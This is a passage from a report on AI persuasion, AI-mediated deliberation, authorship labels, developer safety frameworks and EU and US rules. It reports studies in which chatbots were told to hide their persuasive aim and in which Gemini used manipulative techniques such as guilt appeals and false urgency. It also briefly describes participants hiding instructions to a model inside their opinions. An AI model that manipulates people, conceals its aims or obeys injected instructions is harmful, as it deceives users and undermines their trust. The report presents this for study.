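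In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statement with one by a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. The lead is modest, and the mediators were participants rather than professionals. The researchers had picked them at random, trained them and offered them a bonus. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative but no better at including the minority's view.

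Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after people only exchanged opinions. The same happened in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population. Support for the majority position also rose, however, so some of the new agreement probably came from people in the minority moving toward the majority. They may have responded sensibly to good arguments or reacted to seeing that they were outnumbered, and measuring agreement doesn't show which.

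Critics have objected to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the free exchange he valued. A post on BLOG@CACM, *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. Participants in the experiments never spoke to each other.

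The developers accept much of this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They write that people may be more honest when they give opinions privately and anonymously, but may lose the chance to build trust. They also worry that in large groups, a machine rewarded for approval might produce short, bland statements or include opinions that nobody expressed. For 1,000 people, they suggest 100 tables of ten, then ten clusters of ten tables, then a final round, so that people could check the statement at each stage. But a view held by one person at each table, or 100 people in all, might be dropped in the first round and never reach the later ones.

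Some evidence supports this concern. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. The models summarised the opinions directly, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election or round of criticism, so the study didn't test that system. It suggests that an organiser who replaced the full procedure with a request to an ordinary chatbot would lose some of the protection it gives minorities. People could also try to cheat, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in their written opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this attack.

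Faster mediation also does not give people more time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the original experiments, each question took participants about 15 minutes.

The Habermas Machine also didn't check facts. Its developers deliberately didn't address whether the opinions it received were well informed, and now propose adding an assistant that supplies reliable information. Without such an assistant, a mediator can't protect a group from persuasive machines. If all five members of a group had talked to the same one-sided chatbot the day before, they would probably agree easily, and the group's statement would fairly represent opinions they had taken from the chatbot.

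## Safeguards and rules

People rarely notice when a persuasive chatbot gets its facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on audiences than on whoever builds and deploys the systems. In experiments, accuracy instructions and model refusals limited the promotion of conspiracy theories, but a campaign that wants to mislead people can omit the instruction and choose a model that complies. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler safeguard, telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

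### Labels on written messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested a label disclosing AI authorship on 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. Each participant read one message. Some read that an expert AI model had generated it, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest got no information about the author.

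The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96, so it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the effect. Disbelief can't explain the result, because 94.6 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The label was also new information to most of them, since only 31 percent of the group without a label guessed that an AI had written the message.

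The experiment did give the messages two advantages. The label "expert AI model" is more flattering than the plain one a law would require. The researchers had also removed the errors, so a reader prompted by the label to check the facts would have found nothing wrong.

Some earlier experiments seem to show otherwise. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still move towards its conclusion.

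Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in an AI-generated image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. But learning that an AI wrote an argument for importing cheaper drugs doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

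### Labels in conversation

In a conversation, labeling the persuader as an AI could even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. Participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought its position was fixed in advance.

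Other studies found no difference or the opposite. Boissin and colleagues, cited in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment below, found that conversations were similarly persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. The listeners in de Wynter and Yuan's small study of spoken debates also seemed more critical when they knew an AI might be speaking. The subject may matter, because someone who suspects the authorities of a plot may also distrust a company's chatbot, while few people distrust advice on exercise in that way.

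The label required by law matters less than these studies might suggest, because most chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on which the 2025 *Science* study had found strong effects. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, a version of GPT-5.6, and only the information on the screen around it differed.

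| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

These figures are changes from before the chat to after it, and there was no control group that heard no argument. Comparing the rows is still sound because participants were randomly assigned to them. The AI label had no detectable effect, probably because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

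Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved the shift. People who saw the disclosure argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave sooner. But the effect may come from one especially damaging detail, because the card quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people only that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference. A law that required a plain statement of purpose might therefore achieve much less than the table suggests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested disclosing the aim, the method and the concealment together.

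A warning about intent also doesn't help people tell true claims from false ones, so a health department with an accurate chatbot would presumably lose some influence too. It might also lose goodwill, since people who saw the full disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A dishonest operator could state a false purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want statements of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

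Disclosure is still worth having for reasons other than weaker persuasion. It lets people decide whether to start the conversation, which this experiment couldn't measure because everyone had to complete two turns. It matters most where people would otherwise be wrong about who is writing. Users of Change My View thought they were hearing from a trauma counsellor, and an honest label would have prevented that. People who know that a campaign's "volunteer" is a program may also be more careful about what they tell it.

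### What developers promise

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped testing for it specifically.

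OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For the abilities that OpenAI tracks most closely, the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concludes that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria. The company says it prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, investigates misuse, and believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that it remained to be seen how this would play out in politics.

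OpenAI has a point about remedies, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. But an election result stays in place after voters' opinions have drifted back, and a count of deaths or dollars wouldn't include it. The societal measures OpenAI names concern content provenance, meaning records of where content came from. These may help with faked photographs, but the labelling experiments suggest they would do little to make an argument less persuasive.

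OpenAI (2026) included manipulation again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of these other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing models beforehand.

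The older framework may soon change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update.

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. It reported results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 under its own Frontier Safety Framework, then published the methods and further results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

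### How often a model manipulates and whether it works

The Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each considered a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked to Gemini, which argued for one side without revealing its goal. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants then gave their views again and chose whether to act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

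The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or made-up urgency. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or acted. In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one technique in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent without those instructions.

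| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more views and got more petition signatures | No clear difference |
| Investments | Changed more views and got more people to invest a bonus | Strengthened existing views more often, otherwise no clear difference |
| Supplements | Reversed more views only when told to manipulate | Reversed more views |

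On public policy, one version of Gemini used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other, without a detectable gain in persuasion. A test should therefore measure both techniques and changes in opinion, because counting techniques alone would have made that version look far more dangerous, and measuring opinions alone would have missed the difference in how it treated people. The result fits the earlier finding that political persuasion depends mostly on information, since both versions could supply plenty of it.

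The efficacy figures count a participant who heard a good argument and agreed with it as a success, so they don't show that manipulation changed anyone's mind. For this reason, the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy". Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more. But the researchers didn't assign individual techniques at random, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting.

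The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between British and American participants showed no clear difference. A developer that tests a model on Americans discussing investments therefore learns little about how it would affect Indian voters. A single threshold for "too manipulative" would also be hard to justify.

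The more serious gap for debating machines is that the list of eight techniques omits the selective use of true evidence. The machine in the earlier example, which argued for free buses by citing only the two cities where traffic fell, could therefore get a perfect score on propensity.

OpenAI prefers to monitor how customers use its models. Monitoring can reveal one operator running thousands of conversations, which a laboratory test can't detect, and the number of people reached often matters more than the persuasiveness of each chat. But monitoring doesn't show whether readers changed their minds, and it doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers. The developer's last chance to find a problem in those models is before release.

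### European law

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act could apply to a debating machine. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that it applies only where these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Google DeepMind's researchers deliberately used a broader definition in their study, partly because small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society.

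Suppose the free-bus machine says it is an AI and then cites Alder and Birch without mentioning the eight cities where traffic didn't fall. It has met the disclosure duty, which doesn't cover how a system chooses its evidence. Someone could argue that deliberately leaving out the eight cities is a deceptive technique, but they would also have to show that it impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A changed opinion about bus fares hardly seems harmful enough, so the ban probably doesn't cover ordinary policy advocacy that uses true but selected evidence. It could cover the same selectivity in a system that talked patients out of cancer treatment.

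There are good reasons not to extend the ban that far. Human campaigners select their evidence too, and a regulator would have to decide what a balanced case for free buses looks like. But as a result, the rules mostly don't cover the kind of misleading argument that fact-checks also miss.

A separate EU law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria they use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that this law doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they suggest it as a better model than the AI label. A listener who knew that a bus company had paid for the conversation would at least have a reason to ask about the other eight cities.

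### American rules

The United States has fewer comparable rules. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that two federal bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have required labels on AI-made content, but Congress didn't pass them. A narrower California law, in effect since 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. Operators who disclose the bot aren't liable. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on calls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated voices, but the ruling doesn't cover typed conversations with a campaign's chatbot.

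The chatbot that texted Wisconsin voters in 2026 introduced itself as a virtual assistant, so an identity label would have told them little more. As in Europe, a labeling rule mainly constrains operators whose bots pretend to be human, and it does not affect which parts of a candidate's record a bot brings up.

### Transcripts that researchers don't share

Researchers who study persuasive AI also produce material that could make it more persuasive. For the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues released their analysis code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work. The institute's reasons are that transcripts often contain personal data and that those marked with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train persuasive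 models.

There is evidence for the second danger. In the *Science* study, researchers used past conversations of this kind to make a small open model much more persuasive. Thousands of marked transcripts would make it easier for anyone to do the same.

Withholding the conversations does less to stop a rich campaign, which could collect its own. Participants in the contest were paid about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes, so each cost about £2.80. At that rate, participants' pay for 18,978 conversations would come to about £53,000. A national party could pay that with little difficulty, though it would be a real obstacle for a hobbyist.

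The harm to science depends on what other researchers want to check. They can already rerun the statistics. They can also repeat the basic experiment without the old transcripts, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did when they reused issues and a prompt from the *Science* study and got a shift of about 13 points with a newer model. Repeating the contest would be much harder because somebody would have to recruit and pay another group of champion debaters.

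The leading explanation for AI's advantage depends on a language model's count of claims. Outsiders have the counts, but without the text of the conversations they can't check most of them or look for something else that the persuasive conversations had in common. They also can't measure how often the AI left out evidence for the other side, which nobody has yet done in these experiments.

Removing the opinion scores before release would make the transcripts much less useful for training. In the *Science* study, imitating successful conversations added almost nothing, and the method that worked needed the scores. But removing them wouldn't solve the privacy problem, and it would prevent outsiders from linking what the AI wrote to changes in people's opinions. A better compromise would be to let approved researchers analyse the full transcripts on a secure computer and take away only their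 results, as many already do with medical records. The institute would have to change its policy, which currently doesn't allow sharing transcripts with third parties.
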